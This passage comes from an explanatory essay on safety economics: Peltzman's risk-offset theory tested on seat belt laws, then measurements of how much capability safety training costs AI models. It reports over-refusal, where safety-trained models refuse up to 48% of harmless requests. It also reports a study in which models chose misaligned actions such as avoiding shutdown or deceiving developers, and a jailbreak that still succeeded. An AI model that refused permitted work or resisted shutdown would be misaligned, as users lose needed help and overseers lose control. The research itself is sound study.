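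Amodei doesn't rely on the market alone, either. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for legislation, including mandatory risk assessments and outside testing. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reads Anthropic's share prospectus as a statement that the company won't slow down unilaterally. A race to the top may raise standards that delay developers by a few months, while leaving larger sacrifices to rules that bind everyone.

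Advertising safety can also backfire. By the 1930s, airlines avoided showing mountains, night flights or maintenance work in their advertisements because these might make people think of a crash. In *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, Gioino (2026) argues that Anthropic's warnings reassure corporate buyers but make the general public more afraid of all AI. Whether Ford's 1956 safety campaign taught carmakers a similar lesson is disputed. But a lack of safety advertising doesn't prove that buyers are indifferent to safety. Airline passengers care a great deal about crashes, and an airline with a bad record would struggle to fill its planes.

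### Harm that buyers don't see or don't bear

The main objection is that the worst harms are hidden from buyers or fall on other people. For example, Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its prospectus of October 2026, where it has to tell investors what could go wrong for them, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the company describes such harms only as possible costs to itself. This leaves out people who never bought the product, such as someone in the Netherlands whom a fraud-detection algorithm wrongly flagged. Chakravorti wants Anthropic to publish a second document on risks to the public and to state in it who checks the AI and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it.

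Defenders of the market reply that institutions can expose hidden harm and make buyers or sellers bear external harm. Disclosure, ratings and audits can expose hidden harm. If an annual audit reveals skimping after one period instead of twenty, the premium needed in the earlier example falls from about 16.5 to 0.5. This is a large gain, but it applies only to dangers the auditor knows how to measure, and it does nothing about external harm.

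Liability gives a company a reason to avoid harming outsiders, but a weaker one if the company couldn't pay for all the harm. Suppose skimping on safety saves a company 10 a year and adds a 1-in-1,000 annual chance of an accident that does 100,000 of harm to outsiders. The expected harm is 100 a year, so a company that would have to pay in full has no reason to skimp. A company with assets of only 5,000 expects to pay just 5 a year, less than it saves, so it skimps. Compulsory insurance for the full amount would remove this incentive if the insurer could detect the skimping, because it would then charge about 100 a year more. The incentive would remain for a catastrophe that no insurer could cover.

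These remedies can also conflict. Liability gives a company a reason to prevent harm, but it can also discourage it from writing about the risks. Chakravorti points to Anthropic's warning to investors that its own statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation".

Klein and Leffler accept that reputation isn't always the cheapest solution. Warranties and other enforceable contracts may cost less where a third party can easily measure quality. Where contracts are expensive and the required premium is high, they suggest government minimum standards as an alternative, though these prevent people from buying a cheaper, lower-quality product they would have preferred.

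### What the view predicts

If buyers will pay for safety, sales should move towards safer products after a trustworthy rating or accident record appears, and sellers should improve whatever it measures before any law requires them to. Some buyers should choose the safer product even when it costs more or performs slightly worse. When a new rival enters the market, companies should compete harder to reduce the dangers that buyers can compare, whereas the view that competition erodes safety predicts that they will cut back on safety.

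If buyers pay for safety, AI companies will probably stop their models from inventing facts and deleting files sooner than they fix weaknesses that might matter once in a decade. Companies with valuable brands and long futures are likely to take more care than those that are anonymous or close to failure. Protection for people who aren't customers will probably depend on liability, or on customers' fear of being blamed.

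The view would be less plausible if well-informed buyers refused a measure that was worth more to them than it cost, or if a company dropped a protection its customers valued and kept those customers after they found out. The popularity of a product that is both safer and more capable is weak evidence either way. Cases in which buyers have to give something up for safety, as early buyers of air bags did, are more informative.

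## The view that required safety can cost more than it saves

People who fear competition and people who trust buyers mostly disagree about who will pay for safety. Some economists, most famously Sam Peltzman of the University of Chicago, question whether the measures governments require are worth paying for, for two main reasons. Officials are blamed when a product they approved hurts someone but seldom when a useful product arrives late, so they may wait too long to approve it. Users may also take less care when a product is safer, which would reduce the benefit that justified the rule.

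### What a regulator gets blamed for

Suppose a new product would save 1,000 lives a year, but there is a 2% chance that it has a hidden flaw that would kill 10,000 people. Another year of testing would reveal any flaw. Waiting for the results would prevent 0.02 × 10,000 = 200 deaths on average. But there is a 98% chance that the product is sound, so the delay would also lead to 0.98 × 1,000 = 980 deaths on average among people who needed it. Approving the product now would therefore save 780 more lives on average than waiting.

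The official who decides weighs these deaths differently, because reporters and legislators will ask who approved a product that kills people. Most of the people who die during the extra year of testing never learn that the product could have saved them, and neither do their families. An official who is blamed for every death from the flaw, but for only a tenth of the deaths from delay, compares 200 with 98 and waits. Medicines are the usual example. According to Chicago Booth's *Unintended Consequences*, Peltzman argued in 1973 that a 1962 US law delayed new drugs and that its costs far exceeded its benefits.

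This incentive makes officials avoid visible harm, but it doesn't necessarily make them cautious about hidden harm. If a product slightly raises the rate of a common disease, its victims also never learn the cause, so the same official would have little reason to protect them. Officials also have reasons to please companies. The economist George Hilton pointed out that few people spend their whole career as regulators, so good relations with the industry may help them find their next job. In Peltzman's own later theory, which the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) summarises with approval, a regulator balances the demands of competing groups to win the most political support. Whether that leads to delay depends on which groups are organised enough to complain.

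Established companies are often the best organised, and rules can protect them from new rivals. Around 1914, Americans began carrying paying passengers in their own cars, which were called jitneys. The street railways charged five cents for any distance, so they lost many of their short-distance passengers to the faster jitneys. The railways asked for protection, and regulators imposed restrictions and fees that made jitneys unprofitable.

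A safety rule can have this effect even if nobody intends it. If a required test costs $10 million, a company that sells a million units pays $10 per unit, while a newcomer that sells 10,000 pays $1,000 per unit.

### Peltzman's study of car safety rules

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government began to require seat belts for all occupants, energy-absorbing steering columns, penetration-resistant windshields, dual brakes and padded instrument panels. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without such devices. Those studies assumed that people don't drive differently when their cars are safer.

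In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), Peltzman dropped that assumption. In his theory, drivers trade safety against "driving intensity", which means speed, thrills and anything else they gain by taking more risk. A seat belt reduces the harm a driver would suffer in a crash, so the driver has less to lose from driving intensely and chooses to do more of it.

A simple model in *Automobile Safety Regulation*, a LibreTexts textbook chapter, illustrates how drivers could cancel the whole benefit of a safer car by driving more intensely. If *x* is the risk of an accident and *S* is the safety of the car, driving intensity is *S* × *x*. The driver's satisfaction is intensity times (1 − *x*), or *S* × *x*(1 − *x*), which is highest at *x* = 0.5 however safe the car is. If *S* doubles from 1 to 2, the driver doubles the intensity from 0.5 to 1 and keeps the risk at 50%. An engineer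 who expected the intensity to stay at 0.5 would have predicted a risk of 25%. Drivers with other preferences would keep part of the safety gain, so we can't determine the size of the offset from theory alone.

Peltzman estimated what the death rate would have been without the rules, using earlier trends in deaths and their relation to economic and other conditions. He compared this with the actual rate and found no reduction. His figures over time suggested that fewer car occupants died, but that more pedestrians did and that nonfatal accidents increased. If so, the rules had shifted some of the harm from car occupants to other people.

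He acknowledged in the paper's abstract that his evidence for this shift was mixed. The pattern appeared in data over time but not in comparisons between places. In a longer study, *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), Peltzman found the evidence broadly consistent with some increase in risk-taking, which is a much weaker claim than a complete offset.

### How many extra crashes would cancel the benefit

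The number of deaths is the number of crashes multiplied by the chance of dying in each one. Suppose 100 crashes would kill 10 unbelted people, and belts cut the risk of death in a crash by 40%. With belts, the same crashes would kill 6. The number of crashes would have to rise by about 67% to bring deaths back to 10.

A device that cuts the risk by a fraction *r* loses its whole benefit when crashes rise by *r*/(1 − *r*). An 11% increase is enough to cancel a 10% cut in risk. A complete offset is therefore much more plausible for a weak protection than for a strong one. The devices Peltzman studied were supposed to prevent about a sixth of deaths, so a 20% increase in crashes would have cancelled their benefit. If people also drive faster, each crash becomes deadlier, and a smaller increase in crashes cancels the benefit.

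Seat belts don't protect pedestrians and cyclists, so any increase in crashes only harms them. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) puts annual US deaths at roughly 35,000 inside cars and 5,000 outside them. If every occupant went from unbelted to belted and crashes rose by 30%, deaths inside cars would fall by 7,700 and deaths outside them would rise by 1,500, a net reduction of 6,200. A 54% increase in crashes would cancel the reduction in total deaths.

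### Testing Peltzman's result

Critics soon attacked the statistics. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, objected that Peltzman had combined deaths he should have separated and had used poor proxies. For example, Peltzman counted motorcyclists among the people outside cars, but their deaths can rise simply because more people ride motorcycles. When Robertson corrected for this and removed the doubtful measures, the rules appeared to have reduced deaths, with no sign of riskier driving. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* adds that his equations for deaths over time proved unstable, and his conclusions rest partly on predictions from them.

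Other economists repeated the analysis with different data. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offset in time-series data, but the engineering benefits appeared to far outweigh it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's basic model on richer data and found little or no offset.

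Peltzman no longer defends the statistics. He told Chicago Booth Review, in *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, that the study was "a primitive piece of work" and that he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in to redo it. He stands by the theory, though he has never advised anyone against wearing a seat belt. He says his critics dispute only how much people respond in particular cases.

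#### Seat belt laws

State seat belt laws provide a better test than a national rule, which takes effect everywhere at once and leaves researchers to guess what would have happened without it. New York's law took effect in December 1984, and every other state except New Hampshire passed a general law over about the next eleven years. The timing depended more on crowded legislative agendas than on the number of deaths, so researchers can compare states that had passed a law with those that hadn't yet.

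Cohen and Einav used data on belt use and deaths from all 50 states and the District of Columbia for 1983 to 1997. Once they allowed for lasting differences between states, higher belt use went with fewer deaths inside cars. In a simple comparison without that adjustment, states with higher belt use had more deaths both inside and outside cars, as Peltzman's theory might suggest. The simple comparison is misleading because people are more likely to buckle up where the roads are dangerous.

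They then looked only at the changes in belt use that the laws had caused. Laws that let police stop drivers just for being unbelted raised use by about 22 percentage points, while laws that let police fine only drivers stopped for something else raised it by about 11. When use rose by 10%, deaths inside cars fell by about 1.3%, and deaths outside cars showed no significant change.

The estimate for people outside cars is imprecise, and its margin of error includes an increase of about 2% in their deaths when belt use rises by a tenth. Even then, on the rough annual totals above, about 100 more people would die outside cars and about 455 fewer inside them. In one version of Cohen and Einav's analysis, the stricter laws went with about 8% more deaths outside cars. They can't explain this result, and the effect disappeared in another version.

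*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) reproduced the main results, added data up to 2019 and used newer statistical methods. The stricter laws cut the death rate inside cars by 5–9%. The benefit of the weaker laws was smaller and depended on the method. Deaths outside cars again showed no change in the paper's main results, although some alternative versions point to an offset. With more weight given to populous states, states that moved from a weaker to a stricter law had more deaths outside cars in three of four versions.

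#### Air bags, antilock brakes and racing

*An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006) is the best-known modern support for a large offset. Winston and colleagues followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996, when buyers could still choose whether to have an air bag. Safety-conscious drivers were more likely to get air bags and antilock brakes, so a simple comparison would credit the devices with preventing accidents that careful drivers would have avoided anyway. After allowing for this, the researchers found that neither device had a significant effect on collisions or injuries. They concluded that drivers had used the protection to travel faster.

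Their data support that conclusion only weakly. The original sample contained only 16 accidents with an evident injury or worse. The best estimate was that air bags cut the chance of such an accident by 20%, with a standard error of 25 percentage points. That is compatible with no benefit, but also with a reduction of 40%, the most that government engineers had predicted. Because the study could easily have missed the full benefit, its failure to detect one is weak evidence of an offset.

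Winston and colleagues point out, however, that a driver who offsets the protection of an air bag by driving faster still gains time. A rule that leaves injuries unchanged may therefore still benefit the people it covers. The extra danger to pedestrians is harder to excuse, because they get none of the time saved.

Motor racing is a clearer example of a partial offset. According to the Fraser Institute, Pope and Tollison (2010) found that a compulsory head-and-neck restraint in NASCAR almost eliminated serious injuries to drivers, but accidents per race rose. Racing drivers are paid to go fast and know exactly what equipment they have, so we would expect them to respond more strongly than commuters.

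### Why the estimates differ

Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, trace the disagreement to the data that researchers use. Crash tests measure what a seat belt does in a given impact, but not how people drive. Police reports cover real drivers, but only those who crashed, so they can't show whether belts made crashes more common. Statewide death counts reflect every driver's behaviour, but they seldom show which drivers changed how they drive.

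Studies of crash tests and police reports typically find that seat belts cut deaths by 40–60%, while studies of state seat belt laws find reductions of 4–9%. Much of this gap arises because the larger figures measure the effect of one person putting on a belt, while the smaller ones measure the effect of a law that changed only some people's habits. Maheshri and Winston instead treat the gap as a sign of how badly the larger estimates mislead.

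Before the laws, about 31% of people in the average state wore a seat belt, and the stricter laws raised that share by 22 percentage points. If a belt cuts its wearer's risk of death by 45% and driving did not change, deaths inside cars should have fallen by (0.45 × 0.22)/(1 − 0.45 × 0.31), or about 11.5%. The measured fall of 5–9% is between two-fifths and four-fifths of that.

More careless driving could explain the rest, but so could differences in who obeys the law. The drivers most likely to crash are also the least likely to buckle up, so a seat belt law may mostly affect people who needed it less. The second explanation seems to fit better, because riskier driving should also have killed more people outside cars, and most estimates show no such increase. Most of the evidence on cars is therefore compatible with some offset, but little of it supports a complete one.

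A rule that saves lives can still impose burdens that outweigh its benefits. Maheshri and Winston think seat belt laws came too early, because many drivers found belts a nuisance and about a third went without one in 1995, when nearly every state had a belt law. Those drivers evidently thought belts were more bother than they were worth, but they may have underestimated the danger. By 2023 about 92% of Americans wore belts, and Maheshri and Winston see little sign that many of them mind.

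### The same arguments about AI

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that any deceleration of AI "will cost lives", because AI could prevent deaths from disease, accidents and other causes. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he compared AI executives who ask for regulation to the bootleggers who profited from Prohibition, arguing that the rules would shield their companies from startups and open-source rivals. His firm invests in AI startups, so he also has an interest in the outcome. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made a similar charge when he called Dario Amodei's November 2026 proposals "regulatory capture", as Axios reported that December.

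The argument against delay is strong for an AI tool that finds drugs or reads scans, where a mistake harms a limited number of people. It weakens quickly as the worst possible outcome becomes more severe. If the hidden flaw in the earlier example would kill 100,000 people instead of 10,000, a year of testing prevents 2,000 deaths on average and causes 980. A year's delay also loses only about a year of benefits, while a permanent catastrophe would lose all future benefits. People who disagree about AI regulation may therefore agree that officials are biased towards delay, and differ only over how likely such a catastrophe is.

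Whether a safety rule favors incumbents depends on how it is written. A test that every developer must pay for would burden a startup far more than OpenAI or Google. A rule that covers only frontier models would not apply to most startups, but it could still deter the few that might have grown into serious rivals.

Maheshri and Winston apply their criticism to a product that already contains AI. A US rule requires automatic emergency braking in all new passenger vehicles and light trucks by 2029, at a cost of roughly $500 to $2,000 per vehicle. They call the rule premature because regulators relied on track tests and crash reports, and because some buyers will value the brakes at less than they cost. But a car that brakes for pedestrians also protects people other than the buyer, so the price buyers would pay understates the benefit.

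*AI at the Wheel* (Maheshri, Winston and Wu, 2026) used nine years of data on cars and accidents in Texas to compare otherwise identical cars whose trim levels received driver-assistance systems at different times. The systems cut a driver's risk of any accident by 11–14%, and of a fatal single-vehicle accident by about a third. These figures come from real accidents, so they include the effect of any extra risks that drivers took in response to the systems. Such risk-taking did not cancel the whole benefit, but the figures don't show how much of the benefit, if any, it did cancel.

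McCombs School of Business' *Driving Assistance Systems Could Backfire* reports on a study by Agarwal, Yang and Konana, who used sensor data from 195,743 cars sold in 2018 and 2019 to measure speeding and hard braking. They found that two sets of driver-assistance features affected drivers' behaviour in opposite ways. Some AI safety features may therefore make people more careful.

No one seems to have made a comparable measurement for chatbots or coding agents. A good study would test whether people check an AI's work less, or give it riskier tasks, after its developer adds a safeguard. Gan's figures are the closest, but they concern labs that speed up in response to better safety research, and they come from a model rather than from observation.

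### How to recognise a rule that costs too much

If this view is right, required measures should regularly save fewer lives than engineers forecast, and the shortfall should be largest where users control the danger and know they are protected. Drivers can feel a seat belt but probably never think about the steering column, so the belt should be more likely to change how they drive. Similarly, users may take more risks when an AI company advertises a safeguard, but a filter they never notice is unlikely to have that effect.

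If this view is right, faster approval should save more people than it harms, at least for products whose failures do limited harm. Large companies should support rules that their smaller rivals can't afford, and fewer newcomers should enter the market once those rules take effect. A rule whose benefits last for decades at little cost would count against the view, and the stricter seat belt laws come close. Lobbying by an incumbent is weaker evidence for the view than it looks, because a company whose competitors were pushing it to cut safety would also ask for a rule that binds everyone.

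## How much capability safety training costs AI models

The case for each of the three views depends partly on how large a safety measure's drawbacks are. For AI, one drawback is that a model can lose capability in safety training. Researchers have measured this effect many times since 2021, with results ranging from a loss of 39 percentage points to a gain of almost 5.

Most of them test a model before and after safety training and subtract. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, write this as

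Δ = Φ(θ_before) − Φ(θ_after),

where θ stands for the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour, and Φ is its score on a set of general tests. A model that scores 70 before and 66 after has a tax of 4 points, and one that improves has a negative tax. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, count any improvement as zero, so the tax can't be negative under their definition.

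The subtraction leaves out how much safety the training achieved. A method that lowers the score by 2 points and hardly changes the model's behaviour looks better than one that lowers it by 3 points and stops nearly all harmful answers. The subtraction also leaves out false refusals of harmless requests, unless the tests include such requests. It excludes the developer's time and computing power, and the costs of filters around the finished model. A loss in points can't be converted directly into Leike's measure, the extra computing power needed to get back to the old score.

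An average can also hide a large loss on one task. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) describes an experiment that trained a model on pairs of better and worse answers and repeated the training eight times. The model lost 0.55 points on extracting information, which is too little to distinguish from chance, 3.52 on producing structured data, and 30.16 on a routing task. A company that sells a routing product would care only about the routing loss.

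A reported capability loss of one point may be noise, and an easy test may miss a real loss. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles about AI benchmarks, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. It also cites a study in which the best models scored close together on 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks.

Early measurements were encouraging for large models. In 2021, Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* that simple methods, such as prompting a model to be helpful, honest and harmless, did not reduce the performance of large models. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper (2022) reported losses on some reading and translation tests after training on human ratings, but mixing in ordinary training text avoided much of this loss. Later in 2022, Yuntao Bai and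 colleagues at Anthropic found that similar training hurt small models on many tests but improved models with 13 and 52 billion parameters on questions asked without worked examples.

### The safety tax on reasoning models

Results were less encouraging for reasoning models, which write out a long series of steps before they answer. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied three open-weight, 32-billion-parameter reasoning models that other developers had built from the same non-reasoning model, Qwen-32B-Instruct. The three were s1.1-32B, LIMO-32B and a model that DeepSeek had trained on the reasoning of its larger R1.

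The researchers gave each model five passes over 1,000 harmful questions with safe answers. They compared two datasets. In DirectRefusal, a short, fixed thought precedes each refusal. In SafeChain, another model's long reasoning comes first. They then measured accuracy on competition mathematics (AIME24 and MATH500) and graduate-level science (GPQA), and counted how many of 1,000 new harmful questions received a harmful answer. The results for s1.1-32B were:

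| | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| Reasoning model, before safety training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered accuracy by 31 points and left the model worse at these tests than the ordinary model it came from. SafeChain lowered accuracy by 7 points and only halved the harmful answers. Part of that 7-point loss is uncertain, because AIME24 has 30 questions and the fall from 40% to 30% is a difference of three questions.

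Huang and colleagues report only one reasoning test, GPQA, for the other two models. DirectRefusal lowered each model's score by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered the DeepSeek model's score by 1 point, but harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. LIMO-32B lost 8 points with SafeChain, and its harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. However, they tested a harsh version of that sequence, in which each model's final training stage consisted only of 1,000 answers to harmful questions. This stage took 10 to 15 minutes on eight processors for s1.1-32B. DeepSeek's account of R1, by contrast, describes a final stage that aimed to make the model more helpful and harmless while "simultaneously refining its reasoning capabilities". The 31-point loss therefore seems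 to reflect the crude method used in the experiment more than safety training in general.

### Causes and remedies

#### Training data in another model's style

Many safety datasets contain reasoning written by a different model from the one being trained. Training on it may teach the model an unfamiliar way of reasoning along with the refusals. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested this by having s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of s1.1-32B, rewrite the examples in its own words before training on them. They kept the original example if the rewrite was too long or included comments about the task.

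Before safety training, s1.1-7B averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests. Training on the original DirectRefusal examples reduced this to 18.5%, the 39-point loss mentioned above, while training on the rewritten ones reduced it to 48.7%. Rewriting also raised the final score from 21.1% to 42.3% with the R1-ACT dataset and from 40.7% to 44.1% with STAR-1. It helped most where the original examples had lowered scores most, but the model still lost 9 to 16 points. With DirectRefusal, rewriting also slightly reduced the share of safe responses, from 99.5% to 96.3%.

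Some of the lost accuracy may reflect a limit on output length rather than weaker reasoning. Xie and colleagues allowed 5,000 tokens (word fragments) for thinking and answering together, and a model that thinks at length may have run out. Even before safety training, s1.1-7B scored 28.7% on one of the four tests, half the score of the ordinary model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

#### Copying whole answers

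Training a model to imitate examples gives every token the same weight, although the first few words of a response usually determine whether the model helps or refuses. Fu, Yu and colleagues compared a model with a copy given safety instructions and found that the two differed most in the first ten tokens of a response (*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, 2026).

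One training method gives a frozen copy of the model an extra instruction that makes it refuse harmful requests. The model in training writes its own answer without the instruction, and training shifts its probabilities at each token towards those of the frozen copy. Where the two already agree, training changes almost nothing, so the model should keep most of its other abilities.

The table compares average scores on five tests of mathematics, science and coding. In the third column the models copied another model's answers, and in the fourth they copied safe answers they had written themselves.

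| Model (billions of parameters) | Before safety training | Copying another model | Copying its own answers | Fu and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (0.6) | 51.7 | 39.1 | 44.3 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3 (1.7) | 71.4 | 66.3 | 67.8 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3 (8) | 84.0 | 84.3 | 83.3 | 86.6 |
| R1-Distill (1.5) | 61.2 | 59.8 | 57.6 | 60.9 |
| R1-Distill (8) | 73.0 | 69.5 | 71.1 | 71.8 |

The five models lost an average of 4.5 points when trained to copy another model, 3.5 when trained to copy their own answers, and 0.4 with the new method. The new method also cut harmful answers from 27% to 2% on the largest Qwen3 model.

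That model's 2.5-point gain in capability came entirely from the two coding tests, and the model did slightly worse at mathematics and science. Copying another model's answers raised one of the coding scores by nearly as much, so the gain probably has little to do with safety. False refusals also rose, from 0.8% to 6.2%.

#### Updates that interfere with other abilities

Each step of safety training changes the model's parameters in a direction that makes safe answers more likely. If that change also affects general ability, the model may lose some of that ability. Sun, Zhang and colleagues use one or two hundred examples of each general ability to estimate which directions affect it, and remove those directions from every safety step. For example, if a step in two dimensions is (3, 4) and only the first coordinate affects general ability, the step becomes (0, 4).

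One study tested a correction to two-stage safety training on two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Ordinary two-stage training reduced the Llama model's score for following instructions from 67.3% to 43.3%, while the corrected version reduced it only to 57.7%. The Qwen model's score fell from 64.3% to 51.9% with ordinary training and to 64.0% with the corrected version.

The correction didn't help everywhere. The Qwen model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 73.5% to 72.1% with ordinary training and to 70.6% with the correction. The Llama model also became less safe by one of the four safety tests, scoring 45.8% instead of 59.4%. The correction protects only the abilities a developer thinks to include. When the researchers protected only truthfulness, the Qwen model recovered most of its lost factual accuracy but became slightly worse at following instructions.

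The extra calculations lengthened a training run from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes. In Leike's terms, the method reduces the performance tax by increasing the development tax. That looks worthwhile for a popular model, because the developer pays for training once and every user benefits from the better performance.

#### Rewards that a checker can verify

A developer can also have the model generate its own answers and reward the good ones. A program checks whether a mathematical result is right or a piece of code runs, and another AI model grades safety. Sun, Liu and colleagues combined these rewards with a correction like the one above. Theirs removes only the part of a safety training step that conflicts with reasoning and keeps any overlap that helps. Average scores on five general tests rose by 1.5 points for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, fell by 0.7 for one with 7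 billion and rose by 0.5 for one with 14 billion.

The tax has almost disappeared on those scores, but safety training can still make a model refuse harmless requests. The researchers gave the 7-billion-parameter model harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. It refused 5% of them before safety training and 48% afterwards. When they added similar harmless requests to the training data, the rate fell to 22%. The 0.7-point loss appears to have been measured on the version that refused 48%, because the safety scores reported with each figure match, and a customer would notice that many refusals long before a 0.7-point drop in a test score.

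High rates of false refusal may be avoidable. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a method that recovers safety signals lost in standard reinforcement learning and handles safety separately from usefulness. Across four models, the method cut the safety error rate by 18 to 33 points and raised reasoning accuracy by 0.3 to 4.6 points. On one of them, DeepSeek-8B, the false refusal rate was 25.6% with standard reinforcement learning and 0.4% with the new method.

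Verifiable rewards might also reduce the amount of safety training a model needs. Reasoning training had made s1.1-32B much more harmful, and Huang and colleagues were partly repairing that damage. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, by Cho, Song and colleagues, compares models before and after reasoning training. Harmful answers rose by about 25 percentage points in models that learned by imitation, including s1.1-32B, but fell by about 3 points in models that learned through verifiable rewards. Some of the alignment tax may therefore come from undoing the effects of an earlier training method.

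#### Alignment data from the start

All these remedies apply to a finished model. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) instead changed the text used in a model's initial training. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on text that included about 1% synthetic documents in which AI systems face high-stakes decisions and behave well.

Each test question offered two actions, one of them misaligned because it served a goal such as avoiding shutdown, gaining power or deceiving the developer. The model trained only on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, while the model also trained on the extra documents chose it 9% of the time. On questions from sources that the documents didn't cover, the rates were 40% and 6%. After both models had received the same further training and were prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the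 rates were 34% and 9%.

In Tice and colleagues' experiments, the average score on seven capability tests fell from 49% to 45%, or to 47% if the documents were added only near the end of training. The score on one of the tests, which measures physical common sense, fell from 66% to 55%. They did only one training run of each kind, so they can't tell how much of these drops is due to chance.

### When the tax vanishes

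Robin Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, offers a mathematical definition that helps explain why the results vary so much. A model represents each input internally as a long list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Young assumes that safety corresponds to one direction in this space and each capability to another. The alignment tax rate is

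τ = ‖P_C *v*‖²,

where *v* is an arrow of length 1 in the safety direction and P_C *v* is its shadow on the space that the capability directions span. With a single capability at an angle *α* to safety, τ is cos²*α*.

Suppose that training can move the representation by at most 1 unit and that *α* is 120°, so τ is 0.25. Moving straight along the safety direction gains 1 unit of safety and loses half a unit of capability. A developer who wants to lose no capability can still gain √(1 − τ), or about 0.87 units of safety. Removing the overlap from each training step makes this trade, giving up about 13% of the safety gain to avoid the whole capability loss.

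If the directions are at right angles, τ is 0 and there is no alignment tax. If τ is 1, the developer can't improve safety at all while holding capability fixed.

Because τ is a square, it does not show whether the overlap helps or hurts capability. At an angle of 60°, τ is also 0.25, but moving towards safety now gains half a unit of capability, so the tax is negative. Young says a τ of 1 means that any safety gain requires a capability loss. By the paper's equations, that is true only if the two directions are opposite; if they coincide, safety and capability rise together. τ therefore measures how strongly the two are linked, and a developer also needs the sign of the link to know whether safety training reduces capability.

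Young also finds that part of the tax shrinks toward zero as models grow, unless the number of capabilities grows just as fast. This part arises because unrelated directions overlap slightly by chance in a space with a limited number of dimensions. For *m* unrelated capabilities in *d* dimensions, the expected overlap is about *m*/*d*. With 100 capabilities, it is 2.4% in 4,096 dimensions and 0.6% in 16,384.

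Another part of the tax comes from the tasks themselves and remains at any model size. Persuading and manipulating a reader both require understanding what the reader believes, and the same chemistry can be used to make a medicine or a poison. Young proposes measuring the tax on each task across a family of models to see whether it shrinks towards zero or levels off as the models get larger.

Fu and colleagues found that Qwen3 models trained to copy their own safe answers lost 7.4 points at 0.6 billion parameters, 3.6 at 1.7 billion and 0.7 at 8 billion. This suggests that the alignment tax shrinks as models get larger, but three models can't show where it levels off. The largest model also scored above 95% on two of the five tests, so those two may have been too easy to reveal a loss.

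Young's paper contains no experiments of its own, and its theory covers average behaviour and assumes that training changes the model only slightly. Young expects a higher tax for safety that has to withstand deliberate attacks. Such attacks also make a low tax less impressive, because the safety gained may be incomplete. After the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was trained with Fu and colleagues' method, at least one human-written jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around safety training) still worked on 62% of 159 harmful tasks.

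### How far the figures apply to frontier models

Most of the models in these experiments have between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters, and it isn't clear whether the results overstate or understate the capability loss in larger models. Bai's early results and the Qwen3 figures suggest that larger models lose less. But *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026), a study of three 7-billion-parameter models, warns that abilities may change more abruptly in larger models, which would make good training settings harder to find. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that most recent frontier open-weight models use only some of their parameters at a time. That makes it hard to extrapolate from its own measurements, which cover conventional models of up to 72 billion parameters.

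Sun, Liu and colleagues used their method to train DeepSeek's R1, which has 671 billion parameters and is the largest model in any of these experiments. Its score rose from 38% to 73% on a test of whether its reasoning recognises the danger in a request, while its MMLU score fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. This suggests that the low alignment tax isn't limited to small models, but MMLU mainly tests knowledge, and long reasoning declined most in the early experiments.

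Frontier laboratories rarely publish a before-and-after comparison of capability. OpenAI did so in its GPT-4 technical report (2023), where the model averaged 73.7% on multiple-choice exam questions after its initial training and 74.0% after further training. The further training was meant to make GPT-4 useful as well as safe, so the usefulness part may have offset a loss from the safety part. OpenAI also found that GPT-4's confidence became a much worse guide to whether its answers were right, a disadvantage for users that the exam score doesn't measure.

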